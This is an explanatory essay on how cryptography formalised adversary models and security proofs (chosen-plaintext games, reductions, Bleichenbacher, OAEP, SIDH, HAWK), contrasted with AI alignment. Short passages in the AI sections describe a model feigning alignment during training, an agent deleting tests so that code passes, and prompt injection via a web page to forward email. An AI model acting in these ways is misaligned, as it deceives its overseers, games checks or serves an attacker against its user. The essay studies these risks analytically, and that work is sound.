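# Formal adversary models in cryptography and their absence in AI alignment

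## What is an adversary model, and what does alignment mean here?

Cryptography is the study of methods that protect information from people who want to read, alter or forge it. Since the early 1980s, cryptographers have worked from written definitions of the attacker, called adversary models, which specify what the attacker wants, what they can do, and how often they must succeed before a method counts as broken. AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, is a much younger field, and some of its researchers would like to base it on similar definitions.

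### Ciphers before formal definitions

For most of its history, cryptography proceeded by trial and error. Someone devised a cipher, other people tried to read messages without the key, and if they failed for long enough, people came to trust the cipher. Julius Caesar used ciphers that swap each letter for another. Anyone can break these by counting letters, since the most common symbol in a long message probably stands for the most common letter of the language. The Vigenère cipher, which switches between several such alphabets according to a keyword, went unbroken for a long time, partly because it looked complicated. It was eventually broken, as was the far more elaborate German Enigma machine. Katz and Lindell write in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography* that every historical cipher can be broken completely.

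In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, reviewed the ciphers of his day and showed how easily they could be broken. *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, Gantmann and Akhawe's preface to an English translation, treats the work as a prototype of the modern attack paper, including its snark.

When someone broke a cryptographic scheme, the designer changed whatever had failed, released the new version and waited. This process has no natural end, because a patch addresses the attack that prompted it and gives no reason to think the next one will fail. A company with a product to sell eventually has to stop patching and hope the product is secure. If someone finds an attack later, the company may have no good way to repair what it has already sold.

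Rogaway recalls in *On the Role of Definitions in and Beyond Cryptography* (2004) that before 1982, the only reason to trust a scheme was that smart people had looked for an attack and not found one. That is real evidence, and cryptographers still rely on it for their most basic building blocks. But its strength depends on who looked, how hard, and what they would have counted as a break, and nobody had to write any of that down. In 1982, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali wrote these details into a definition of secure encryption and proved that a particular scheme met it, provided that a certain mathematical problem is hard.

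### The four parts of an adversary model

Katz and Lindell give the general form of such a definition, in which a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break". This definition has four parts. The goal is what the attacker must achieve to win. Access is what the attacker can observe and interact with. Resources include computing time and the number of attempts. The fourth part is the success rate that counts as a break, which must be specified because an attacker can always guess and will sometimes be right, so no designer can promise a rate of zero.

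A password rule from 2006, since replaced, shows all four parts of an adversary model. The *Electronic Authentication Guideline*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets four levels of assurance for logging in to government systems. At the lowest level, an attacker who knows the user name but has no prior knowledge of the password may have at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of guessing it online over the life of the password. The attacker's goal is to get into one chosen person's account. The attacker's access consists of the login page and the user name. The resource that matters is the number of guesses the system allows before the password changes. The maximum success rate is 1 in 1,024.

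With that written down, an engineer can check a design by arithmetic. There are 10,000 four-digit PINs, so if the system picks one at random, nine guesses give the attacker a 9 in 10,000 chance of finding it. That is just within the limit, and a tenth guess would exceed it. A random six-digit code allows 976 guesses.

The arithmetic also shows how much hangs on the exact wording. In the current rules, NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, a system must disable a password after at most 100 consecutive failed attempts. NIST describes the number as a compromise between the risk of a lucky guess, with a six-digit code as the example, and the trouble of recovering a locked account. A hundred guesses at a six-digit code succeed 1 time in 10,000, which looks comfortable by the older standard. But the limit applies to *consecutive* failures, and NIST recommends disregarding earlier failures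 once the real user logs in. Against a six-digit code that never changed, a patient attacker could make 99 guesses between one login and the next, and would pass the 976th guess in the tenth round. The same lock meets the 2006 limit if the attacker's resource is one run of guesses, and misses it if the resource is the life of the code. (NIST now wants at least 15 characters where a password is the only check, which puts this particular attack out of reach unless the password is a common one.)

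The attacker's access matters even more. Suppose the attacker has copied the server's password file. A well-run server keeps only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse, so the attacker still has to guess, but can now do so on their own computer with no lockout. NIST's *Strength of Passwords* puts the speed of such guessing at many billions of hashes per second, and concludes that a password has to be orders of magnitude more complex to survive it than to survive guessing at the login page. At one billion guesses per second, trying every six-digit code takes a thousandth of a second. Deliberately slow hash functions increase that time, but they can't do much to protect such a short code. In 2006 NIST counted an offline attack as impractical only if it took on the order of 2^80 operations, which would take nearly four million years at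 ten billion per second.

None of the four parts specifies the attacker's strategy. The attacker may work through a dictionary, try the names of the victim's children, or do something nobody has thought of, and the limit must still hold. Katz and Lindell stress that cryptographers make assumptions about an attacker's abilities but not about how the attacker uses them, because past attempts to foresee strategies have failed. The result is a worst-case guarantee that covers every attacker with the assumed abilities, whatever method they use.

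An attacker's success rate usually rises with its resources. Bellare (1999), in *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, gives a bound on that rate for a widely used way of authenticating messages. The bound's main term grows with the square of the number of genuine messages the attacker has seen, so doubling the messages quadruples that term. Mathematics can't settle how much risk is too much, and Rogaway leaves that decision to whoever uses the scheme.

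### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers almost always assume that the attacker knows how the system works. This is Kerckhoffs's principle. *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) states that the security of a system must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that designers should consider everything else, including the algorithm, public knowledge. The principle was the second of six requirements that Kerckhoffs set for military ciphers. He had the telegraph in mind and wanted a system that the enemy could steal without causing trouble. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system".

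The reasoning is practical. A widely used cipher sits in thousands of machines or programs, and an enemy needs to get hold of only one of them to learn the design. The owner can replace a lost key but can't make the design secret again. Gantmann and Akhawe think people tend to forget that the argument also depends on being able to replace keys. Kerckhoffs's third requirement was that correspondents be able to change the key at will.

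So a designer may not count the attacker's ignorance of the design as protection. A login system that is safe only until someone learns that its lockout counter resets at midnight is already insecure by Kerckhoffs's standard, even if no outsider has noticed the flaw. The principle rules out any argument for security that assumes the design is secret. It does not require anyone to publish a design, and government agencies often keep theirs secret as one more obstacle. But publication lets outside experts look for faults, while the owner of a secret design may have trouble telling whether it would stay secure if it became known.

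### Adversary models and threat models

Security engineers also use the term "threat model," usually for something broader. In *Computer Security and the Internet* (2021), van Oorschot explains that a threat model identifies the threats, the people or things behind them, and the routes of attack that a system's designers intend to defend against, and that it should record what they have decided to leave out. Van Oorschot's list of attacks on passwords includes online and offline guessing, keyloggers, someone watching the screen, links to fake sites, theft of the device, server break-ins, and security questions that a stranger can answer to reset the password.

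NIST's 1-in-1,024 rule covers only the first item on that list. NIST points out that phishing and keystroke logging work as well against a long password as against a short one. A login system could meet the guessing limit and still admit an attacker who deceives the help desk over the phone.

Definitions of an adversary model vary. Van Oorschot's describes an attacker's objectives, likely methods, capabilities, funding, and position inside or outside the organisation. This is a useful checklist, but it includes methods, about which Katz and Lindell make no assumptions, and it has no success rate. *The Role of the Adversary Model in Applied Security Research* (Do, Martini and Choo, 2018) chiefly recommends that authors clearly define the adversary's goals, assumptions and capabilities, which suggests that many do not.

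An adversary model is a precise statement of all four parts, whereas a threat model is a looser description of what might go wrong and who or what would cause it. In alignment writing, "threat model" often means a story of how an AI system comes to do harm, and researchers disagree about which story to prepare for.

### Four terms from AI

Alignment is a problem at all because of how developers build AI systems. Nobody writes out a language model's behaviour line by line. Developers train the model, which means adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well on some measure, and the measure is only a stand-in for what they want. If human raters do the scoring, training favours answers that raters like, and raters sometimes prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A model is misaligned to the extent that it ends up pursuing something other than what its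 developers intended. (Some writers put the intentions of users, or the interests of society, in the developers' place.)

A policy is the rule that determines a model's outputs in every situation. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains systems by reward. A language model's policy assigns a probability to each possible reply to any text the model might receive, including texts no one has written, so testers see only a sample of it. Two policies can match on every tested input and still differ on an untested one.

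A red team is a group of people, or of other AI models, assigned to make a system fail. Penetration testing in computer security is closely related. Van Oorschot describes it as customers or their hired consultants looking for weaknesses by breaking into the customers' own live systems with permission. A red team for a language model might spend a week trying to get it to reveal the recipe for a poison. If the team succeeds, the developers know they have a problem. If it fails, they know only that this team didn't find a way, which is roughly the position cipher designers were in before 1982.

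Deceptive alignment is the possibility that a model behaves well in training in order to act differently later. Suppose training leaves a model with a goal that its developers did not intend. If the model can tell when it is in training, and can work out that its developers would train the goal away if they saw signs of it, then behaving well until training ends serves that goal. Developers observing the model during training could be unable to distinguish it from an aligned one.

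### Attacks on AI systems, and harm from the systems themselves

Someone who coaxes a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent is attacking the chatbot, or at least its safeguards. So is someone who hides instructions in a web page, hoping an AI assistant will read the page and forward its owner's email. Each attacker has a goal, some access (a chat window, a web page) and a limited number of attempts. Success may take some work to define, but it is fairly clear whom the adversary model would describe.

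Suppose a programmer asks an AI agent to make a piece of software pass its tests, and the agent deletes the tests. The programmer made an ordinary request in good faith, and the harm came from the model's own policy. Deceptive alignment would be a more extreme case of the same kind, because the model itself would be looking for ways around its developers' checks, much as an intruder does. The categories can overlap, as when a person discovers and exploits a flaw that training left behind, but the pure case involves no outsider.

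Cryptographers state who the attacker is, what the attacker may do and what counts as a break. They then prove that any successful attack would solve a problem they believe to be hard. Alignment researchers have no agreed definition of this kind. When the harm comes from the model itself, they have not settled whether there is an attacker at all.

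## How does a cryptographic definition and its proof work?

In the late 1970s, the leading idea for a public-key cipher was a function that anyone can compute but only one person can reverse. Cryptographers call this a trapdoor function, and RSA is the best-known example. To write to Alice, Bob uses her public key to apply the function to his message and sends her the result. The cipher counted as secure if only Alice could recover the message.

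Goldwasser and Micali raised two objections to this standard in *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), the full version of their 1982 paper. A function that is hard to reverse on a typical input may still be easy to reverse on the inputs people actually use, such as English sentences. It may also reveal part of a message even when the whole message cannot be recovered. They had in mind card games played over the telephone, where a player who learns only the colour of a hidden card spoils the game. Richard Lipton had found that a published scheme for telephone poker leaked one bit of information about the hidden cards.

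The first objection applied even to a cipher that came with a proof. Michael Rabin's cipher squares the message modulo n, keeping only the remainder after division by n, where n is the product of two secret primes. Rabin proved that anyone who can find square roots for a modest fraction of such squares can also factor n. His proof uses the root-finder to build a factoring algorithm, which picks a random number, squares it modulo n, and runs the root-finder on the result. Each square has four roots, and the root-finder can't tell which one the algorithm started from. Half the time it therefore returns a root that is neither the original number nor its negative, and the two roots together reveal a factor of n.

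But suppose the root-finder works only on squares of genuine messages, which make up a tiny fraction of the numbers below n. Given the square of a message, it returns that same message, which doesn't help factor n, and it almost always fails on the square of a random number. An eavesdropper with this tool could read all of Alice's mail and still be unable to factor n. Rabin's theorem is correct, but it applies to random numbers, and real messages aren't random.

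### Secrecy as a comparison

Goldwasser and Micali replaced the requirement that nobody can recover the message with a stronger one, that the ciphertext (the encrypted message) should be of no use to an eavesdropper. They defined this by comparing two guessing games. In the first, the attacker guesses some fact about a randomly drawn message without seeing anything. In the second, the attacker chooses which fact to guess, sees the ciphertext, and then guesses. A scheme is semantically secure if no attacker with realistic computing power does noticeably better in the second game than in the first.

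The comparison is needed because an attacker may already know a lot about the message. If a general sends "wait" nine days out of ten, an attacker who always guesses "wait" will be right 90% of the time. No cipher can prevent that, but a cipher can ensure that intercepting the day's message doesn't raise the figure above 90%.

Shannon had defined perfect secrecy in much the same way in 1949, but against an attacker with unlimited computing power. That standard requires a new key for each message, as long as the message itself. Goldwasser and Micali could keep keys short because they assumed a limit on the attacker's computing power.

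Semantic security is awkward to work with because it covers every possible fact about every possible set of messages. Goldwasser and Micali therefore also gave a simpler definition, in which the attacker only has to tell the encryptions of two messages apart, and proved that any scheme that meets it is also semantically secure. Cryptographers now usually start from a version of the simpler definition.

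### The chosen-plaintext game

Goldwasser and Micali's attacker was an eavesdropper on a public-key system, who could encrypt any message because the encryption key was public. If the sender and receiver share one secret key, an outsider can't encrypt messages with it. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 2000) therefore gave the attacker an encryption oracle, a service that encrypts any message on request without revealing the key.

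Gaboardi and Stoughton, in *Formal Proofs for Cryptography*, let the adversary choose messages to be encrypted because outsiders often influence what other people encrypt. For example, someone could email a document to a company and then watch the encrypted copy travel to the company's backup server.

The game has two players, an attacker and a referee, and runs as follows:

1. The referee picks a random key and keeps it secret.
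2. The attacker submits messages one at a time, and the referee returns the encryption of each. The attacker can study each answer before choosing the next message.
3. The attacker names two messages of equal length, m0 and m1.
4. The referee flips a fair coin, encrypts m0 or m1 accordingly, and sends the attacker the result, known as the challenge.
5. The attacker may ask for more encryptions, and then guesses which message the challenge contains. A correct guess wins.

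The two messages must have equal length because most ciphers don't hide how long a message is. Because the attacker chooses the messages, a proof of security covers every such pair. If no attacker can find two messages whose encryptions it can tell apart, then an eavesdropper can't tell an encryption of "hire" from an encryption of "fire".

Three of the four parts of an adversary model are now defined. The goal is to guess the coin, the access consists of the oracle and the challenge, and the resources are computing time and the number of requests. The remaining part is the success rate.

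### Advantage, the security parameter and "negligible"

An attacker who guesses at random wins half the time, so one half is the baseline. The attacker's advantage is the distance between its probability of winning and one half. An attacker who wins 51% of games has an advantage of 0.01. One who wins only 40% has an advantage of 0.1, because reversing every guess would win 60%. (Bellare and colleagues use a scale twice as large, so that advantage runs from 0 to 1.)

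The limit can't be exactly zero, because one guess at a random key of n bits succeeds with probability 2^-n. Cryptographers therefore require the advantage to shrink very fast as the key gets longer. The security parameter n, usually the key length in bits, sets the scale of a scheme. An attacker counts as efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n^3.

An advantage is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it stays below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. By this standard 2^-n is negligible and 1/n^10 is not, even though 1/n^10 is only 2^-70 at n = 128. Going from 128 to 256 bits divides 1/n^10 by 1,024, while 2^-n falls from 2^-128 to 2^-256. This definition fits the definition of "efficient" because an efficient attacker can repeat an attack only polynomially many times, and a negligible quantity multiplied by a polynomial is still negligible.

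A scheme is secure against chosen-plaintext attack, or CPA-secure, if every efficient attacker has a negligible advantage in the game.

A guarantee that holds only once n is large enough doesn't help an engineer choose a key length. Bellare and colleagues prefer to state the greatest advantage any attacker can get from a given amount of time and number of requests. They count requests separately from time because an attacker can usually run computations on its own machine more easily than it can obtain genuine ciphertexts.

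### Why encryption has to be random

Suppose a cipher is deterministic, so the same message always produces the same ciphertext under a given key. The attacker asks for the encryption of "hire" and keeps the ciphertext. It then names "hire" and "fire" as its two messages. If the challenge matches the ciphertext it kept, the message is "hire", and otherwise it is "fire".

This attacker wins every time, with one request and one comparison. Making the key longer or the cipher harder to reverse doesn't help, since the attacker never tries to reverse it. RSA fails in the same way if Bob simply applies the RSA function to his message, and there the attacker doesn't need the oracle, because anyone can encrypt with the public key.

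If the rules barred the attacker from requesting encryptions of its own two messages, deterministic ciphers could meet the definition, but the definition would miss a real weakness. An eavesdropper can see when a deterministic cipher encrypts the same message again, and one who learns what a ciphertext meant will recognise it the next time. The rules therefore allow these requests, and a scheme must remain secure despite them. Kalai (2025) explains in *Lecture 6*, a set of MIT course notes, that a CPA-secure scheme must either use randomness or keep track of what it has already sent, for instance with a counter.

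Goldwasser and Micali chose a randomized scheme that encrypts one bit at a time and gives each bit many possible encryptions. The receiver publishes n, the product of two secret primes, and a number y that is not a square modulo either prime. To encrypt a 0, the sender squares a random number modulo n. To encrypt a 1, the sender also multiplies the result by y, modulo n.

With n = 21 and y = 5, the possible encryptions of 0 are 1, 4 and 16, and those of 1 are 5, 17 and 20. The receiver knows that 21 is 3 times 7 and can decrypt by dividing by 3. Encryptions of 0 leave a remainder of 1, and encryptions of 1 leave a remainder of 2. Anyone can factor 21, but when the primes are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way to tell the two groups apart without the primes.

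### Hardness assumptions

Goldwasser and Micali proved that any efficient attack on their scheme would yield an efficient method for separating the two groups. They could not prove that no such method exists. Gauss discussed the problem in 1801, and mathematicians had found no efficient solution since, but there was no known way to prove it hard using complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. The unproven claim that no efficient algorithm solves the problem is called a hardness assumption.

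The evidence for a hardness assumption, like the old evidence for a cipher, is that capable people have tried to break it and failed. The proof lets those people concentrate on a few simply stated problems instead of examining every new scheme for every possible weakness. Such an assumption can still fail. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography now protecting the internet.

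Even a weak attack on this problem would be enough to solve it. Suppose a program separates squares from non-squares with 51% accuracy, and nobody can tell which of its answers are right. To classify a number z, a cryptographer multiplies it by perhaps a hundred thousand random squares. The products are all random squares if z is a square, and all random non-squares if it isn't. The cryptographer runs the program on the products and counts how often it answers "square", then does the same with numbers known to be squares. If the two rates agree, z is almost certainly a square, and if they differ by about two percentage points or more, it almost certainly isn't. Goldwasser and Micali used this argument to show that, for a given n, the problem is either hard for nearly all inputs or easy for all of them. A cipher needs the problem to be hard for nearly all inputs because it uses randomly chosen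 numbers.

### A reduction in full

A reduction is a procedure that turns any successful attacker on a scheme into a solver for the problem the scheme relies on. A scheme for two people who share a secret key shows every step and is simpler than Goldwasser and Micali's.

The scheme uses a pseudorandom function, F. Given a key k and an input r, F returns a string, written F_k(r), that looks random to anyone without the key. LibreTexts' *CPA Secure Encryption Based On PRFs* illustrates the idea with an enormous table of random strings that Alice and Bob share. To send a message, Alice picks a row, uses its string to disguise the message, and sends the row number with the result. An eavesdropper sees the row number but doesn't have the table. Nobody can store a table with 2^128 rows, but F lets Alice and Bob compute any row from a short key.

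To disguise the message m, Alice uses XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Applying the same string twice restores the original. If m is 1011 and the string is 0110, the result is 1101, and combining that with 0110 gives 1011 again. Alice picks a fresh random r of n bits for each message and sends

(r, F_k(r) XOR m).

Bob reads r, computes F_k(r) with his copy of the key, and applies XOR to recover m. For simplicity, m and F_k(r) are also n bits long.

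The hardness assumption is that no efficient program can tell F from a truly random function, which returns a fresh random string for each new input and the same string when an input is repeated. To test a program, called a distinguisher, cryptographers let it query a sealed box that contains either F_k with a random key or a truly random function. The distinguisher then answers "F" or "random". Its advantage, δ, is the difference between how often it answers "F" with F_k in the box and with a random function in the box.

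The assumption has to be limited to efficient programs. Gaboardi and Stoughton point out that even with 8-bit inputs and outputs there are about 10^617 possible functions, and a 128-bit key can select at most about 3 × 10^38 of them. A distinguisher with unlimited time could try every key and check whether any of them produces the box's answers.

Suppose an attacker does well in the chosen-plaintext game against this scheme. A distinguisher can run that attacker as a subroutine and play the referee. The distinguisher doesn't know the key, so it queries the box wherever the real referee would compute F_k.

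When the attacker asks for the encryption of a message, the distinguisher picks a random r, XORs the box's output on r with the message, and returns the result together with r. When the attacker names m0 and m1, the distinguisher flips a coin to choose one and encrypts it in the same way, using a new random value r*. The attacker then guesses which message was encrypted. The distinguisher answers "F" if the guess is correct and "random" otherwise.

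If the box contains F_k, everything the attacker receives has the same distribution as in a game with the real referee, so the distinguisher answers "F" exactly as often as the attacker wins that game.

If the box contains a truly random function and r* differs from every r that the distinguisher used for the attacker's other requests, as it usually does, then the box's output on r* is a uniformly random string independent of everything else the attacker saw. XORing either message with this string gives another uniformly random string, so the challenge carries no information about the coin, and the attacker wins with probability exactly one half.

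Occasionally r* matches an earlier or later r, and then the attacker may win for certain. For example, suppose the attacker requests encryptions of an all-zero message. Since XOR with zeros changes nothing, each answer contains the box's output on some r. If r* equals one of those r values, the attacker can XOR the challenge with the matching output and read the message. Each request has a 1 in 2^n chance of matching r*, so with q requests the probability of any match is at most q/2^n. Even if the attacker wins whenever there is a match, its overall probability of winning is at most 1/2 + q/2^n.

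The distinguisher's answers in the two cases differ by at most δ, by the definition of δ. The attacker's probability of winning against the real scheme can therefore exceed 1/2 + q/2^n by no more than δ:

probability of winning ≤ 1/2 + q/2^n + δ.

This completes the proof, because an attacker that wins 51% of its games could be turned into a distinguisher that has an advantage of at least 0.01 − q/2^n and takes only slightly longer to run than the attacker. If F is pseudorandom, no such efficient attacker exists.

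### What the bound is worth

If n = 128 and the attacker makes 2^40 requests, the middle term is 2^40/2^128 = 2^-88, or about 1 in 3 × 10^26. That many requests, about 1.1 trillion, would take nearly 13 days at a million per second. With n = 32, the same number of requests would make the term 256, and the bound would be useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

The last term, δ, matters more. In *Notes for Lecture 5*, from a cryptography course at Berkeley, Trevisan (2009) gives typical figures for a 128-bit pseudorandom function. Cryptographers conjecture that the advantage of an attacker who performs up to 2^60 operations may be at most 2^-40. With that value for δ, the attacker's probability of winning exceeds one half by less than one in a trillion. But δ is 2^48 times larger than the middle term, so nearly all of the permitted risk comes from the unproved conjecture.

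The game also has only one challenge, whereas real correspondents have many secrets to protect. Bellare and colleagues define a stricter version in which the attacker submits one pair of messages after another, and the referee encrypts either the first message of every pair or the second of every pair. They prove that an attacker who submits q pairs has at most q times the greatest advantage in the single-challenge game.

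They also show that the loss can be real, using a deliberately bad scheme that sends a message unencrypted with probability 1/q. With q = 1,000, an attacker with a single challenge benefits from the flaw in about one game in a thousand, while an attacker with a thousand pairs sees at least one unencrypted message about 63% of the time.

For the scheme with the pseudorandom function, multiplying by 2^40 raises the middle term to 2^-48, which is still tiny, but it also raises a δ of 2^-40 to 1, which leaves no guarantee. The scheme may still be secure, but this method of proof gives too loose a bound to show it. Bellare and colleagues recommend proving security in the stricter game directly, and their bound for a close relative of this scheme does not multiply δ by the number of requests.

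### One scheme, every attacker

The definition requires the designer to fix one scheme first, and that scheme must then resist every efficient attacker, including attackers designed by someone who has studied it. If the order were reversed, the definition would require only that for each attacker, some scheme defeats it, and the scheme could be different each time. This is a far weaker property, and roughly what designers achieved when they patched each cipher after each new attack.

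Goldwasser and Micali noticed a subtler version of the same problem. A proof might show that every attacking program fails once the key is long enough, but the length needed may depend on the program. Alice has to publish her key before the eavesdropper chooses a program, so she can't know how long to make it. To avoid this, they modelled attackers as circuits, each built for a particular key length, and required the size of the smallest successful circuit to grow faster than any polynomial in the key length.

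The worked reduction applies whatever method the attacker uses, because the distinguisher only sends the attacker ciphertexts, receives its messages and reads its final guess. Gaboardi and Stoughton carry out the proof in EasyCrypt, a program that checks each logical step, and represent the attacker as an unspecified procedure. Their theorem requires only that this procedure always finish and that it not tamper with the referee's private memory. Their bound has the same two terms, δ and the number of requests divided by 2^n.

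This is why the proof needs no list of attacks. In *Foundations of Cryptography*, Goldreich considers trying to list all the undesirable situations infeasible and error-prone. The reduction covers even attacks that have not been invented yet, provided they are efficient and follow the rules of the game.

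## What does a security proof leave out, and what happens when an attack comes?

Real attackers sometimes have access that the security game doesn't include. The proof may also contain a mistake, or the problem it assumes is hard may be easier than anyone thought. Cryptographers have encountered all three, and there were several surprises about hard problems in 2026.

### Attackers with more access than the game allows

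The chosen-plaintext game lets the attacker have messages encrypted but not ciphertexts decrypted. The scheme in the worked reduction, which sends (r, F_k(r) XOR m), is secure in that game but insecure against an attacker who can have other ciphertexts decrypted. Flipping the last bit of the second part flips the last bit of the decrypted message. An attacker can therefore flip that bit in the challenge ciphertext, have the result decrypted, and flip the bit back to read the message, however good F is. Goldwasser and Micali's scheme has the same weakness, since multiplying a ciphertext by a random square gives another encryption of the same bit. With n = 21, multiplying 17 by 4 gives 5 modulo 21, and both 17 and 5 encrypt a 1.

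In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher's *Chosen Ciphertext Attacks Against Protocols Based on the RSA Encryption Standard PKCS #1* showed that web servers could accidentally help an attacker decrypt messages, even though the RSA function was still as hard to reverse as ever. To open a secure connection, a browser of the time put a secret into a fixed format with random padding and encrypted the result with the server's RSA key. If a server decrypted something that didn't fit the format, it often sent back an error message. RSA also lets anyone turn an encryption of a number into an encryption of a multiple of it, without knowing the number. An attacker who had recorded a connection could therefore send the server altered copies of the ciphertext and watch for errors. Each reply revealed a little about the secret, and Bleichenbacher estimated that about a million replies would reveal all of it.

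The PKCS #1 padding had no proof that could fail, but a proof in the chosen-plaintext game would have made no difference, because that game has no server and no error messages. A better game had existed since 1991, when Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon published a definition in which the attacker may also request the decryption of any ciphertext except the challenge. This gives the attacker more help than any real server would, so it covers error messages and every other partial answer, and the designer doesn't have to predict which ones a server might give. A scheme that is secure under this definition is called secure against chosen-ciphertext attack, or CCA-secure. Alice and Bob can achieve this if Alice adds to each ciphertext a tag that only someone with a second secret key can compute, and Bob refuses to decrypt anything with a wrong tag.

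The old padding stayed in use for compatibility, with patches meant to hide the errors. Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young reported in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat* (2017) that variants of the attack still worked against servers belonging to 27 of the 100 most popular web domains.

Paul Kocher had already found a leak that needs no error messages. In *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (1996), he pointed out that a computer using a secret key takes slightly longer on some inputs than on others, in a pattern that depends on the key. With enough measurements, an attacker can work out the key. Cryptographers call this kind of leak a side channel, and power consumption is another. The oracle in a security game returns only an answer, so the usual proofs don't cover how long the answer took.

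*Remote Timing Attacks Are Practical* (2003), by David Brumley and Dan Boneh, showed that such small differences can be measured over a local network, even though network delays might be expected to hide them. The attack extracted a private key in about two hours from a server running OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. A standard defence is to scramble each input with a fresh random number before the computer applies the secret key, so the attacker no longer controls what is being timed.

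Cryptographers can also include leaks in the game. Silvio Micali and Leonid Reyzin proposed a way to do so in *Physically Observable Cryptography* (2004). But someone still has to measure how much a particular chip leaks.

### A gap in a famous proof

After Bleichenbacher's attack, the PKCS #1 standard recommended a different padding, OAEP, which did have a proof. Bellare and Rogaway had introduced it in *Optimal Asymmetric Encryption* (1994). The sender uses two hash functions to mix the message with a random string, then applies a trapdoor function such as RSA. The proof treats the hash functions as random oracles, truly random functions that anyone, including the attacker, can use only by asking the referee. The reduction can therefore see every question the attacker asks.

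The idea was that nobody could make a valid ciphertext without first asking the oracles about its contents, so an attacker would learn nothing from having it decrypted. This holds until the attacker receives the challenge, which is a valid ciphertext that someone else made. The attacker might be able to alter it into another valid one without asking the oracles about the new contents. Victor Shoup found this gap and showed in *OAEP Reconsidered* (2001) that no proof of the usual kind could close it for every trapdoor function. He imagined a trapdoor function that is hard to reverse but lets anyone flip chosen bits of the hidden input by changing the output. OAEP with that function fails in the chosen-ciphertext game.

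RSA doesn't appear to have this property. Eiichiro Fujisaki, Tatsuaki Okamoto and colleagues gave a correct security proof for OAEP with RSA in *RSA-OAEP Is Secure under the RSA Assumption* (2001), so nobody had to replace the scheme. But the new bound was much weaker. An attacker with advantage ε yields an RSA solver that succeeds with probability only about ε². If the attacker's advantage is one in a million, the solver works about once in a trillion tries.

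At the same conference, James Manger showed that an implementation of RSA-OAEP could still leak information in the way Bleichenbacher had exploited. A careless server might report which of two checks an invalid ciphertext had failed, and an attacker would then need only about a thousand replies to decrypt a message encrypted with a 1,024-bit key. This practical attack doesn't contradict the proof, which is valid for a game where the referee gives the same reply to every invalid ciphertext.

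### Koblitz and Menezes against "provable security"

OAEP became an example in a wider dispute over security proofs. Neal Koblitz, a co-inventor of elliptic-curve cryptography, and Alfred Menezes published *Another Look at "Provable Security"* in 2007, after circulating it for three years. They argued that few people were reading security proofs closely, since such a well-known proof could be wrong for seven years. They preferred the word "argument" to "proof", because outsiders take "proof" to mean that nobody can break the product. They also complained that cryptographers would publish a reduction that loses a huge factor and then recommend key sizes as if it lost nothing.

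Menezes later helped show that such a factor can correspond to a real attack. In *Another Look at Tightness* (2011), Sanjit Chatterjee, Menezes and Palash Sarkar considered a message authentication scheme with many users, each with their own key. The natural reduction loses a factor equal to the number of users. Suppose there are 2^20 users, about a million, with 80-bit keys, and the attacker obtains every user's tag on the same message. The attacker can then test each guessed key against all the users at once, and should find somebody's key after about 2^60 guesses. An engineer who ignored the lost factor would have expected 2^80.

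In *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), Oded Goldreich wrote that it felt ridiculous to have to answer Koblitz and Menezes, and that they misunderstood what theoretical research in cryptography had been doing for 25 years. Ivan Damgård was milder, arguing in *A "Proof-Reading" of Some Issues in Cryptography* (2007) that theorists and practitioners alike often overlook or misread what a security proof means in practice. Bellare had been asking colleagues to state bounds in actual numbers since the 1990s, so the critics' complaint about loose bounds already had some support in the field, but they were right that many papers still didn't give the numbers.

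Katz and Lindell accept in their textbook that a scheme proved secure can still fail in the real world. They count it as a strength of the approach that an attacker has only two places to look, the definition, which may not match the real setting, and the assumption, which may be false. OAEP showed that the proof itself can also be wrong. Computers can now do much of the work of checking proofs. In *Beyond Provable Security* (2011), Gilles Barthe, Benjamin Grégoire and colleagues produced a machine-checked proof for OAEP using a forerunner of EasyCrypt.

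### SIDH and HAWK

A proof can also be correct, and its model realistic, while the problem it assumes is hard turns out not to be. In 2011 David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed SIDH, a method for two people to agree on a secret key, meant to resist even quantum computers. Both people start from the same elliptic curve, and each takes a secret route to a new curve and sends that curve to the other. As far as anyone knows, finding a route between two such curves is hard. But for the scheme to work, each person must also reveal where their route takes certain points of the starting curve. SIDH therefore relied on the stronger assumption that the route stays hard to find even for someone who knows where those points go.

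In July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru showed in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* that an attacker can use the points to find the route. Their program took about an hour on one processor core to recover a key for the smallest version of SIKE, an encryption scheme built on SIDH. NIST had picked SIKE for further study only weeks before. Longer keys would not have made SIKE secure, because the attack's running time grows only polynomially with key length.

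An attack did less damage to HAWK, a digital signature scheme and another candidate in a NIST competition. A digital signature lets anyone check who sent a message. HAWK's secret key is a neat description of a lattice, a regular grid of points in hundreds of dimensions, and its public key is a scrambled description of the same grid. An attacker can try to forge signatures by recovering a neat description. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the model Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that makes this search much faster. Earlier researchers had shown that such a symmetry would permit an attack, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find.

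The search still takes exponential time, but the exponent is roughly half what the designers assumed. For HAWK-256, a small version, the expected number of steps to recover a key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) puts the running time at about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, explains that HAWK-256 is a weakened version that the designers released as a challenge and did not propose for real use. Doubling the key length would restore the lost security but remove most of HAWK's appeal, which was its efficiency. No deployed system uses HAWK, and the attack doesn't carry over to Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising.

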